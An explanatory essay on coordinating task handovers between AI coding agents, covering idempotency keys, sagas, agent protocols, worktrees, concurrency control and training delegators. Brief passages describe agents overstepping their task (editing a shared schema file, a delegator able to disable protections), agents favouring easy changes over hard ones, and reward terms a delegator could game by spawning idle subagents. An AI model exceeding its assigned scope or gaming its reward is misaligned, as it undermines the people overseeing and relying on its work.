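If an engine receives no response from A, it can't determine whether A failed before applying its script or applied it and then lost its connection. The script may run twice if the engine retries, or never run if it doesn't. Engines generally retry, and Temporal tells programmers to make activities idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing. Setting an order's delivery date to 12 May is idempotent, but moving it back by one day isn't, because a second run would move it again.

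Programmers can give other operations the same property with an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended effect:

1. The workflow creates the key before the first attempt, for example "delivery dates: apply migration".
2. Every attempt sends the same key with its request.
3. The receiving system checks whether it has seen the key. If not, it makes the change and saves the key with the result, in a single transaction.
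4. If it has seen the key, it makes no change and returns the saved result.

The third step has to be a single transaction, because a system that crashed after making the change but before saving the key would repeat the change on the next attempt.

The key must also stay the same across attempts. Temporal gives each attempt its own task token, so using that token as the key would make every retry look like a new request. The workflow's identifier combined with the activity's identifier works better, as long as the workflow doesn't reuse the activity's identifier for another step.

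Agents complicate this because, unlike an ordinary program, they may not send the same request on each attempt. B may write a different script from A's and call the new column "deliver_on" instead of "delivery_date". If the key is calculated from the script's text, the two scripts will have different keys and both will run. If the key names the purpose instead, only the first script will run, but B then has to read the returned result and use A's column name in the rest of its work. If B assumes that its own script ran, its next query will fail.

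Keys would also help with the payments that Zhu and Wang describe, where the system declared a worker dead and let another worker spend its allowance. If the payment service had supported keys and the system had retried the original payment under its original key, the service would have returned the first result without paying again. But a key does nothing about other changes a former owner makes.

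### Undoing work that is half done

Worker A may lose the migration when it has added the column but filled in only some of the dates. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such cases in 1987. They were concerned with database transactions that ran for so long that holding locks until the end would block everyone else. They split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga, and paired each short transaction with a compensating one that undoes its effect. If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, the system carries out either

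T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it gives up after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

In the migration, T₁ adds the column, T₂ fills in dates for old orders, and T₃ makes the shop's code start using the column. If A loses the task after T₂, the engine clears the dates (C₂) and then removes the column (C₁), in that order because C₂ needs the column to exist. The engine could also keep A's work and have B start at T₃, which saves work if the dates are correct. In the example above they are wrong, so the engine must at least run C₂ before B can begin.

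A compensation doesn't restore the past exactly. If the shop has already emailed customers the wrong dates, the only compensation is a second email with a correction. Temporal's *Crafting an Error Handling Strategy*, a course for programmers, teaches the saga pattern alongside cancellation. In a handover, cancellation has to come first, because if the engine removes the column while A is still acting, A may add it again.

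In an ordinary workflow, the programmer writes the compensations in advance. An agent that decides its steps as it goes would have to register a compensation before each step, while it is still running and knows what it is about to change. The compensations should also be idempotent, since the engine may have to retry them too.

### When the delegator's own workflow ends

A worker's task may involve many steps and further subagents, and Temporal can run it as a child of the delegator's workflow. If the parent completes, fails or times out, the engine can terminate the child, send it a cancellation request, or leave it running. The programmer chooses among these options, which Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* describes.

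Termination, the default, prevents the worker from continuing for a delegator that no longer exists, but it gives the worker no chance to clean up, so the orders table may be left with half its dates. A cancellation request is safer for the migration because it lets the worker undo its changes first. Leaving the worker running suits a permanent handoff, provided someone else will receive the result.

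Even after the engine has recorded the child as terminated, an activity that is already running can go on changing the database, because it receives the cancellation only at its next heartbeat. The policy also has no effect while the parent is open, so a delegator that keeps working but loses track of the worker does not trigger it.

### What agent protocols offer

Many agents delegate tasks to agents that other companies run, and the delegator's workflow engine can't control those agents. The engine then depends on a protocol that both sides support, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for delegating tasks between agents. Google introduced A2A in 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation.

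A2A gives every task an identifier and a state, such as working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. The delegator can look up a task's state, list its tasks and ask the other agent to cancel one, but according to the specification "success is not guaranteed". The specification also requires an agent to reject further messages to a task that has ended. This rule would prevent a delegator from accidentally restarting a stopped worker, which can happen in Claude Code.

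The A2A protocol deliberately hides how the other agent works, so the delegator has no access to that agent's tools, memory or plan (Ghumare 2026, *A2A v1.0*). It therefore can't check which processes the worker has left running. It may also receive no further updates after a cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method* page for its version of the cancel command tells users to expect none. The documentation for Agno, a framework that supports A2A, warns in *Cancel Agent Task* that the status "canceled" does not prove that an active worker has stopped.

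Ghumare also points out that an A2A request normally waits until the task has ended or needs input, so a twenty-minute job can exceed the connection's time limit. The delegator then receives an error, although the worker may still be busy. The delegator should look up the task before treating this error as a refusal and doing the job itself, because otherwise the two agents could duplicate the work.

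The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and a tool can itself be a long-running agent. Under MCP's *Tasks* extension, a server can answer a request with a task identifier, which the delegator uses to check on progress. The server must durably record the task before sending the identifier, so the delegator can treat the identifier as the confirmation it needs before taking the migration off its plan.

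However, that first reply can get lost. TinyFish's *MCP's New Tasks Primitive Formalizes the Handoff Problem* criticised an earlier, experimental version because a delegator that lost the reply could not retry without risking a duplicate. The current version still lets the server choose the identifier and no longer has a command for listing tasks, so the delegator has no standard way to find the task. An idempotency key chosen by the delegator would solve this if the server supported it.

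MCP guarantees even less than A2A about cancellation. The server only has to acknowledge the request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The delegator may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the request. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that the experimental version returned the task's state in reply to a cancellation. The July 2026 version returns only an acknowledgement. A delegator can therefore follow the protocol and still appoint a second worker while the first is running. It would be safer to keep checking until the server reports that the task has ended, and to use fencing tokens or separate files if that report never comes. If the server reports that the task was completed, the delegator has a finished migration to check and does not need a second worker.

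Handoffs work differently in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a handoff as a tool that the model can call, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The switch happens within a single run, so the two agents don't compete to answer the customer. By default, the second agent receives the whole conversation, including any plan the first agent wrote there. The handoff does not stop programs that the first agent started or undo its half-finished changes, so the first agent has to do both before it calls the tool, or at least mention the programs and changes in the conversation.

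### Agents that change their plans

Critics object that agents rarely follow a fixed plan. In Airflow, a programmer defines the tasks and their order as a graph, and if a task disappears from the graph during a run, Airflow marks it as "removed". An agent, however, may revise its plan after every test result. Replay makes such revisions harder to support, because the workflow's code has to produce the same sequence of steps each time it runs, and a language model given the same question twice may propose two different plans.

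The usual reply is to treat each model call as an activity. The workflow is then a short loop that gets the next action from the model, carries it out, records the result and repeats. After a crash, the engine reads the model's earlier answers from the log instead of requesting new ones. The plan can change at every turn while the loop stays the same, and ordinary code can still enforce budgets and prevent two agents from receiving the same step. UT Austin recommends a similar compromise, with a language model in the lead and limits written in code, for work whose division into tasks changes as evidence arrives. Stately's *The event log* describes an early version of a library that rebuilds an agent's state from its log, including which actions it has started and which are "still owed". An agent taking over a task could start with that list.

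This answers the objection about replay, but it makes the log longer. Each completed activity adds at least three events, and Temporal terminates a workflow whose log exceeds 51,200 events. An agent that ran every tool call as an activity would reach the limit after at most about 17,000 calls. A long project therefore has to run as a series of workflows, each starting with an empty log.

The engine also depends on agents to report changes of plan. Suppose the delegator decides halfway through the migration that delivery dates belong in a separate table. The migration is now pointless, but the worker will finish it unless the delegator tells the engine to cancel it.

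An engine also cannot make overlapping tasks independent. UT Austin discusses an experiment in which Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The agents coordinated through scripts and files, and each claimed a task before starting. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same first bug, and their fixes overlapped. The extra agents did not help until Anthropic changed the tests so that an established compiler handled most of the files and each agent faced different failures. This was only one project, and it used simple scripts instead of a full workflow engine, but an engine that assigned the same tasks would have had the same problem.

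An agent can also go beyond its step. While building the web page, the shop's agent may find that the delivery-date column does not exist yet and add it to the schema file itself. The engine's record cannot prevent this, and neither can the lock on claims in Anthropic's agent teams.

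## The case for separate copies and a single writer

Because both agents edit the same schema file, the shop's agent can get in the worker's way by adding a column to it. If each had its own copy of the code, the edit would not reach the worker until someone combined the copies. Some builders of agent systems therefore think exclusive ownership is the wrong aim. They give each agent a copy, merge the copies afterwards, and accept that the agents' work will sometimes overlap. Others doubt that work from several authors will fit together even after a clean merge, so they let many agents read and advise but only one write.

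### Worktrees, clones and merges

Git, the version control system that most programmers use, stores a project as a series of commits, which are snapshots of its files. A branch is a line of commits that can develop separately from the rest. A clone is a second copy of the whole project, including its history. A worktree is a lighter alternative to a clone. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that worktrees give each agent its own folder, branch and index (the list of changes that will go into its next commit) but share one store of past versions.

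When an agent finishes, Git can merge its branch into the main one. Git finds the last commit the two branches share and works out what each has changed since. It keeps both sets of changes if they are in different places, but stops and reports a conflict if both branches changed the same lines.

With separate worktrees, the delegator's outdated schema file would no longer erase the worker's new column. Git would compare both versions with the original and keep both the column and the delegator's small change for the web page. Reclaiming the migration would also be easier, because the delegator could leave the worker's branch unmerged and start another worker in a fresh worktree. Any late write by the first worker would land on the abandoned branch. This only works if workers can't merge their own branches.

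Duplicate work can be deliberate. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development*, three agents implement the same refund specification in different ways, and the team then picks one version or combines them.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describe CAID, a system built around worktrees. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which others, then assigns the parts to engineer agents. A part v is ready to assign under this rule:

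ready(v) ⇔ u ∈ C for every part u that v depends on

Here C is the set of parts already in the main branch. If the web page depends on the migration, nobody starts the page until the migration is in the main branch. Each part then goes through these steps:

1. An engineer does the work in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits the result.
2. The manager tries to merge the commit into the main branch.
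3. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer that made the commit fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict in its worktree and submits the work again.

Besides relying on merging, CAID has the manager give files that depend closely on each other to the same engineer and tell engineers not to commit changes to certain shared files. CAID scored higher than a single agent on two benchmarks of long programming jobs with all three language models that Geng and Neubig tried, but it cost about 1.7 to 4.3 times as much.

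Merging still needs a lock. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that creates a worktree for each task and locks the repository during a merge, so that steps from two tasks can't get mixed up. The lock covers only the merge, so other agents can keep working on their tasks. If the folder isn't a Git repository, the assistant edits the user's files directly, without this protection.

Worktrees separate code, but *Spec-Driven Development* warns that agents in different worktrees still share databases, network ports and outside services. In the migration case, the worker's saves would no longer trigger the test watcher, which would react only to files in the delegator's worktree. But the delegator's saves would still trigger it, and the tests would reset the database where the worker is trying out its script. Each worktree therefore needs its own test database. Deleting a worktree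 when a task is finished, as CAID does, also doesn't stop a program that an agent started there.

### Optimistic concurrency

Git looks for conflicts when branches meet. Optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed for databases in 1981, can check for them without branches. In its simplest form, a write fails if the state has changed since the writer read it:

1. An agent reads a file and notes its version number.
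2. It works on a new version without locking the file.
3. It sends the new version together with the number it noted.
4. If the file still has that number, the storage system saves the new version and raises the number. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent has to start again from the current file.

This check would stop the delegator's late save after a stalled model call, just as a fencing token would. But if both agents read the same version of the schema file and the delegator saves first, its save succeeds and the worker's fails, even though the worker owns the task. A version check prevents agents from overwriting changes they haven't read, but it doesn't enforce ownership.

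In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried this method after its agents had trouble with a lock on a shared coordination file. The method was simpler and more robust than the lock, but the agents still had equal status and no assigned roles, and they avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes.

Checking only the file an agent writes can miss changes to other files it relied on. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method, which records everything an agent reads and holds its writes in a private buffer. At the end, the system accepts the writes only if nobody has changed anything the agent read.

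This rule is harsh for agents, which often search a whole repository before they start. If another agent adds a line to a log file that the first agent had read, the first agent has to redo its work, even though the line doesn't affect that work. Redoing it can take many minutes of reasoning, compared with milliseconds for a database. In tests that Lyu and colleagues designed to provoke conflicts, the method was slightly slower than running the agents one after the other.

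### Data types that merge automatically

Some data can be merged without refusing any writes. Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, are designed so that all copies become identical once they have received the same changes, whatever order the changes arrive in. The simplest example is a set that agents can only add to. Two copies, A and B, merge into their union, which has these properties:

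A ∪ B = B ∪ A and A ∪ A = A

The copies can therefore be merged in any order, and receiving the same change twice does no harm. More elaborate data types handle text and structured documents. Kleppmann, who argued for fencing tokens, designed one with Alastair Beresford in 2017.

Many changes don't have these properties. If one agent sets a delivery date to 12 May and another moves it one day earlier, the result is 11 May or 12 May depending on which change comes first. Lyu and colleagues object that CRDTs suit only operations whose order doesn't matter and can't protect a rule that involves several pieces of data.

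For example, a CRDT could store the list of columns in the orders table. If the worker adds "delivery_date" and the delegator adds "deliver_on", the merged list contains both. Every copy agrees, but the table has two columns for the same date, and different parts of the shop's code may use different ones.

### Cursor's planners and workers

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the design that Cursor settled on in early 2026 after experiments in which agents built a web browser from scratch. In an earlier version, one agent was responsible for planning, starting workers, reviewing code, editing and merging. It sometimes did the work itself, started too few workers or failed to merge their changes properly. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles.

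In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for. It examines the state of the project and creates specific tasks, but it writes no code. It gets no information about which agent takes a task, or whether any agent does. When part of the job is large enough to separate, the planner starts a subplanner, which is fully responsible for that part and can start subplanners of its own.

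Workers pick up the tasks. Each has its own copy of the repository, works on its task until it is done, and doesn't communicate with other workers or planners along the way. At the end it writes a single handoff, which the system sends to the planner that requested the task. (Cursor uses "handoff" for this report, while OpenAI uses the word for a transfer of control.)

In its handoff, the worker reports what it did, what it found, any concerns and any departures from the task. After the migration, for example, it might report that it left the delivery date empty for orders that never shipped. The planner receives this as a new message, fetches the latest code and can create another task to handle those orders on the web page, even if it had already considered its own work finished.

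A planner that writes no code can't overwrite a worker's files with its own outdated edits. This design gives less protection against abandoned tasks, because a planner that doesn't know whether anyone has picked up a task can't tell if the worker is slow or missing.

Cursor originally used an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of the work and kept hundreds of workers from trying to merge at the same time. It became a bottleneck because all work had to pass through it. Cursor tried changing the integrator's prompt, then removed the integrator, since the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour during a week-long run, and an integrator handling them one at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each.

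Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct. Under that rule, one typo or changed interface could hold up the whole system, as workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Without the rule, a worker could leave an error outside its task for another agent to repair. When several agents edited the same file or reorganised the same code, Cursor tolerated the conflict and let it settle, because preventing every conflict would have made the system more complicated.

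In a later run, agents divided the browser's code into many self-contained packages. The project was badly broken at first but worked again within a few days. Lin still thinks such a system needs a separate "green" branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

This is encouraging evidence for tolerating overlap, but it comes from a research project where Cursor expected the code to be imperfect and a mistake that lasted an hour did little harm. Lin describes the error rate as small and steady without giving a figure, and the commit count includes repairs to other agents' work. The design also gives up one advantage of separate copies, because workers push their own changes to the shared branch and a worker that has lost its task could still push changes late.

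### Cognition's case for a single writer

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took a much stricter view in 2025. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued in the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (summarised in *Cognition / Devin*) that agents need to share the full record of their work, because a short description of a subtask leaves out decisions that other agents have already made. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's account of a session with Yan, compares splitting up a task to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost.

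Yan also argued that every action involves decisions that the agent may never state, for example about style or unusual cases. Separate copies don't stop two agents from making incompatible decisions. The migration worker may store delivery times in Greenwich time, while the agent building the web page assumes they are in the shop's local time. Each piece of code is reasonable on its own, and Git can merge the two without a conflict, but some customers will see the wrong delivery day.

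Cognition announced in April 2026 that it now used multiple agents for a few specific purposes. Yan wrote on the company's blog that it now thinks a narrower class of multi-agent system works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes the changes.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes Cognition's methods, including one in which Devin writes the code and a separate agent reviews it. The reviewer sees only the changes at first and looks up whatever else it needs, so it doesn't have to process hours of earlier work. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and Cognition classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. Devin then uses what it knows about the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's points to act on.

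In the shop example, the original agent would keep the migration and ask a reviewer to look for mistakes. If the reviewer noticed that the script gave delivery dates to orders that never shipped, it would report this and leave the script alone. Only the original agent edits the script, so the code needs no handover. But the reviewer may want to run the tests, which reset the test database. So even an agent that never edits the code can interfere with the work, unless it has its own database.

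With a single writer, the migration and the web page can't progress at the same time. Cognition itself doesn't apply the rule to whole projects. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), published a month before Yan's revised argument, introduced a coordinating Devin that divides a large job among others. Each runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a separate terminal, browser and development environment. The coordinator can message or stop them, read the full record of their work, and resolve conflicts between their changes.

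The two positions are compatible if "single-threaded" applies to each part of a job. One suggested use is replacing a set of icons throughout a program, with a separate copy of Devin working on each independent part. Each part then has one writer, which is close to the exclusive ownership that leases and workflow engines are meant to provide. ZenML reports that Cognition still has trouble getting one agent to pass on a discovery that should change another's work, and that it rejects loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other as mostly a distraction.

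### When merged copies are still wrong

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that many apparent failures of communication between agents are really failures to control simultaneous access. *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, as the paper's subtitle puts it, applies to agents that share something they can all change, such as a code repository. Two of the errors it describes are especially important for handovers:

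- A lost update occurs when two agents start from the same version of a file and the later save erases the earlier change. This is how the delegator's old schema file erased the worker's column.
- A stale read occurs when an agent acts on information that another agent has changed since the first one read it.

Agents are prone to stale reads because they spend seconds or minutes reasoning between actions, while saving a file takes milliseconds. Another agent can change the same files several times while the first is still deciding what to write.

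Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that one agent renames while another is writing code that calls it. Their agents share a file system, but the same error can occur with separate copies:

| Step | Agent A's copy | Agent B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads utils.py, which contains the function f_A | B reads the same version |
| 2 | A works out how to write a new feature that uses f_A | B renames the function func_A |
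| 3 | A writes main.py, which imports f_A, and its tests pass | B's tests pass too |
| 4 | Git merges A's branch | Git merges B's branch without a conflict |

Git doesn't report a conflict, because A changed main.py and B changed utils.py. But the merged program fails when it runs, and the slides for *Position* show the error: "ImportError: cannot import name 'f_A' from 'utils'". Separate copies prevent many lost updates, but they can make stale reads last longer, since A won't find the new name until it fetches B's changes.

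CRDTs don't solve this either, because they would make every copy contain the same two files, with the same broken import. Yang and colleagues object that confidence in such methods "conflates convergence with semantic correctness", meaning that copies can be identical and still contain a program that doesn't work.

However, they recommend separate branches as one option, provided that automated checks and tests decide whether a merge can go ahead. They cite CAID as evidence that this can work when checking takes little effort. Their comparison of the methods is mostly qualitative, so it doesn't establish how much checking is worthwhile.

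### What tests and a final repair pass can catch

Supporters of separate copies can reply that the error caused by renaming the function is easy to fix. Any test that loads main.py after the merge will fail, and the error message will include the missing function's name, so a repair agent can correct the import in seconds. If Cursor's green branch contained this error, the repair pass would probably fix it before a release.

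The tests have to run on the merged code, because A and B both pass when tested separately. The safest procedure is to test each merge before allowing the next, but this brings back the integrator's bottleneck. With a two-minute test suite, it allows only 30 merges an hour. Testing several merges together is faster, but if the tests fail, someone has to find the change that caused the failure. A regular repair pass avoids the wait, but it lets other agents build on broken code in the meantime.

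Tests also miss errors they weren't written to catch. The shop's tests might check that every order has a delivery time without checking its time zone. A repair agent may not notice a wrong time zone either, because the code runs normally. Lyu and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees only the merged code has to guess what each author intended. Cursor's written handoffs would help only if the worker knew to mention its choice of time zone.

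Lyu and colleagues observed a less obvious failure on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of computers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of a service that will later receive a small share of the traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed, and B copied the faulty version into the canary before A had repaired the original. A then repaired only the services on its list, so the canary still had the faulty version when both agents reported success.

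If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the correct version. The agents changed different things, so dividing the writes between them didn't prevent the error. A final check didn't help either, because A saw the new canary but decided it was outside its task. The canary wasn't running yet, so nothing would have raised an alarm until the next release sent customers to it.

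Lyu and colleagues' remedy is a system that tells an agent when something it has read changes and lets the agent decide what to redo. In one run, B learned that A had repaired the service, and 6.4 seconds after A's change, B corrected only the version in the canary. In five of a hundred trials, however, an agent received such a notice but misjudged whether the change affected its task.

The system also requires most tools to include a way to undo their changes, so that it can reverse writes made in the wrong order. This is necessary because many live systems, such as a shop's production database, can't be copied for each agent and merged later. Even Lyu and colleagues give up the optimistic approach for emails and payments, which can't be undone. Their system fixes an order among the agents at the start, and an agent can't send an email or make a payment until every agent ahead of it has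 finished.

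## The case for training agents to let go

The main argument for training agents to let go of a task without being forced to is that the mechanisms for forcing them have limited reach. A system that holds back an email until other agents have finished works only for email that goes through it. A lease covers only the files that someone listed, and a workflow engine controls only the steps it assigns. A delegator with a command line can reach much more. It can restart a service or log in to a machine that nobody thought to protect, and with administrator rights it may be able to switch off the protection itself.

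Some evidence suggests that such habits depend on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that built a browser game under three prompts, one of which put a single agent in charge. The prompts made little difference, but the models coordinated very differently. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes merged.

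### When an agent may drop a goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out a theory of this in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their terms, an agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting it at least until

B(p) ∨ B(p will never be true) ∨ B(q is false)

where B means that the agent believes what is in the brackets, and ∨ means "or". The agent may drop the goal once it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer needed.

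Suppose a user wants old orders to have delivery dates, and an agent hands a worker the migration that would add them. If the agent then deletes the migration from its plan, it gives up a goal it should keep, because the dates are still missing, still possible to add and still wanted.

The delegator should drop its intention to write the migration itself. Cohen and Levesque treat an intention as a persistent goal to do something oneself, which can have its own reason. Here the reason is that no other agent owns the migration. Once the worker confirms that it has the task, that reason no longer holds, and the delegator may drop the intention while keeping the goal of getting the migration written. If the worker crashes and the delegator reclaims the task, the reason applies again.

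The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to handovers. First, its conditions depend on what the agent believes, and a delegator may wrongly believe that a worker has accepted the task. Second, the conditions allow an agent to drop an intention but don't require it to, so they don't stop the delegator from writing a second migration after it has lost its reason to. A clean handover needs a stricter rule, under which an agent must drop an intention once the reason for it is gone.

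Levesque, Cohen and José Nunes extended the theory to teams in the same year. A member of a team with a joint goal may stop working towards it if it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer needed, but it then has to let the others know. If the user tells the delegator that the shop no longer wants delivery dates, the delegator has to tell the worker, which would otherwise finish a useless script. Likewise, the worker has to tell the delegator if it discovers that the dates can't be calculated.

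Strictly, the team members must reach mutual belief, in which each believes the news, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Messages over an unreliable network can't guarantee this, so in practice a message and an acknowledgement have to be enough. The duty also covers only the state of the shared goal, so a delegator could fulfil it without mentioning the test watcher it left running.

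### Who owes what after a delegation

Nobody can look up what a language model believes, so a theory that depends on beliefs is hard to check. Munindar Singh's *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999) treats commitments as debts between agents instead, which a harness could record. In simplified form, C(x, y, p) means that x, the debtor, owes it to y, the creditor, to bring about p. The delegator in the online shop starts with the commitment C(delegator, user, working delivery dates). Singh's operations on commitments include these four:

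| Operation | Effect | What it would mean for the delegator |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Another agent replaces the debtor | The worker now owes the user the result, and the delegator owes nothing |
| Assign | Another agent replaces the creditor | The delegator's session is ending, so the worker will owe its result to a second agent |
| Release | The creditor frees the debtor | The delegator tells the worker that it no longer needs the migration |
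| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The delegator tells the user that it can't deliver the feature |

Singh's "delegate" operation fits a permanent handoff but not an ordinary subagent, because a delegator using a subagent still owes the user a working feature. A second commitment, C(worker, delegator, finished migration), alongside the delegator's commitment to the user, describes that case better. To reclaim the migration, the delegator releases the worker from this second commitment. If the delegator cancels its commitment to the user, it should also release the worker, since nobody needs the result any more.

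None of the four operations takes away anyone's ability to write. After a delegation, the delegator no longer has to produce the migration, but it still can. Letting go therefore requires another commitment, from the delegator to the worker: C(delegator, worker, no changes to the schema file while the worker has the migration). The worker could release the delegator from it for a particular edit, such as correcting a spelling mistake.

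Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of delegation is useful for deciding when to let go. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that they distinguish levels of delegation, from merely relying on another agent to an agreement in which that agent adopts the task. A delegator that drops the migration because it notices another agent working on the orders table is merely relying on that agent, which has promised nothing and may stop at any time. The delegator should wait until the other agent agrees to take on the migration before dropping it.

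Programmers could write rules like these directly into the code of earlier agents. They can give a language model the same rules as instructions, but its habits come largely from training.

### How Kimi's Agent Swarm learned to delegate

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company used this method to train the delegator in a system called Agent Swarm. The delegator decides how to split up a task, creates subagents and gives them their parts.

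Training changes only the delegator. The subagents are frozen, which means they run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot did this because the score for a final answer reveals little about each agent's work. Whether the answer is right or wrong, some subagents may have done well and others badly. Training therefore treats the subagents' reports as part of the delegator's environment.

The reward for an attempt is

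r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. The first, r_parallel, rewards the delegator for starting subagents, because otherwise it may learn to do everything alone, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But a delegator could earn this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

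Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

For each stage t, the formula adds the delegator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent working in parallel. The training tasks include searches across many sources, analysis of long documents and bulk downloads. They are hard for a single agent to finish within the limits, so the delegator has a reason to split them up even without an instruction in the prompts.

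The step limit discourages the delegator from redoing a worker's task after the worker finishes, but not from giving the same task to two workers at once. Suppose the delegator takes one step to start a worker on the migration, and the worker needs 20 steps, for a total of 21 critical steps. If the delegator waits for the result and then writes the migration again itself in 20 steps, the total rises to 41. But if it gives the migration to two workers at once and each needs 20 steps, the total is still 21. Nothing in the reward refers to duplicate work, and early in training r_finish could even count both copies as completed subtasks.

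The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. Much of that gain probably comes from keeping the delegator's context short, since a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot has since released newer models, including the much larger K3 (Kimi, 2026).

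### Learning from examples in SearchSwarm

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, taught delegation without a reward. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. The method had three stages:

1. They wrote detailed instructions for delegating and had existing models follow them on research questions.
2. They kept the delegator's record only if its final answer was correct, and removed records with faults such as invented sources or repeated identical tool calls.
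3. They trained a smaller model on the remaining records, which included the work of both delegators and subagents.

Some of the examples paired a strong delegator with weaker subagents by design, because unreliable reports forced the delegator to define tasks and check results more carefully.

The instructions require a delegator to brief a subagent as if it were a new colleague, explaining why the task matters, what the delegator has already established and which leads it has ruled out. With shorter briefs, subagents tended to investigate facts the delegator had already confirmed. The reason for the task also gives the subagent the q in Cohen and Levesque's definition, which it needs to recognise that the task has become pointless.

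Before training, the smaller model never used a subagent, even with the full instructions. Afterwards, calls to subagents made up over 70% of the delegator's tool calls on BrowseComp, and it scored 68.1%, compared with 43.4% for the original model working alone. Lan and colleagues conclude that delegation needs explicit training, but their results suggest that this depends on the model. The larger DeepSeek V3.2 delegated much more often when it received the full instructions, and its score on 200 BrowseComp questions rose from 50.0% to 57.7% without any training.

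The trained delegator also learned to check its subagents' work. It often used its own tool calls to open pages the subagents had cited and confirm their conclusions. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, opening pages made up 26.4% of its tool calls and searching made up 11.1%.

But the training data could still contain duplicate work. A delegator that repeated a subagent's whole search and then answered correctly would pass the main filter. The filter for repeated tool calls probably wouldn't catch this either, because the delegator's record contains the subagent's report but not its individual searches.

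### Rewarding the workers separately

In a newer method, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained the delegator and the subagents together. The delegator's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For the subagents, another language model acts as a judge and labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines what training does with the subagent's behaviour:

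| Label | Team did better than its average on the question | Team did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reinforced | Left alone |
| Neutral | Reinforced | Discouraged |
| Harmful | Left alone | Discouraged |

The judge's instructions list "duplicated work" as neutral. If a team succeeds, training therefore reinforces a subagent that repeated another's search just as it reinforces one that found the answer. The judge could also label an accurate duplicate as helpful, because it receives the subagent's task, report and evidence but no full record of what the other agents did.

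On BrowseComp, this method reached 73.5% accuracy and needed 244 critical steps per question, compared with 72.5% and 403 for the same model before reinforcement learning. Training only the delegator, as Moonshot did, lowered accuracy to 70.4% and raised the number of steps to 422. Training a delegator can therefore make it worse, although this result comes from one model on one benchmark, and Moonshot's approach clearly worked for its own larger model.

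Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the delegator's need to search again, although they didn't measure this. If they are right, giving a delegator reliable workers is one way to stop it from redoing their work.

Other methods lower the reward when the work uses more resources. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains a delegator to make plans that take few resources to carry out, and *COLLATOR* (2026) counts the tokens its workers use. Duplicate work then lowers the reward, but so does useful work of the same length, and the delegator might save more by delegating less.

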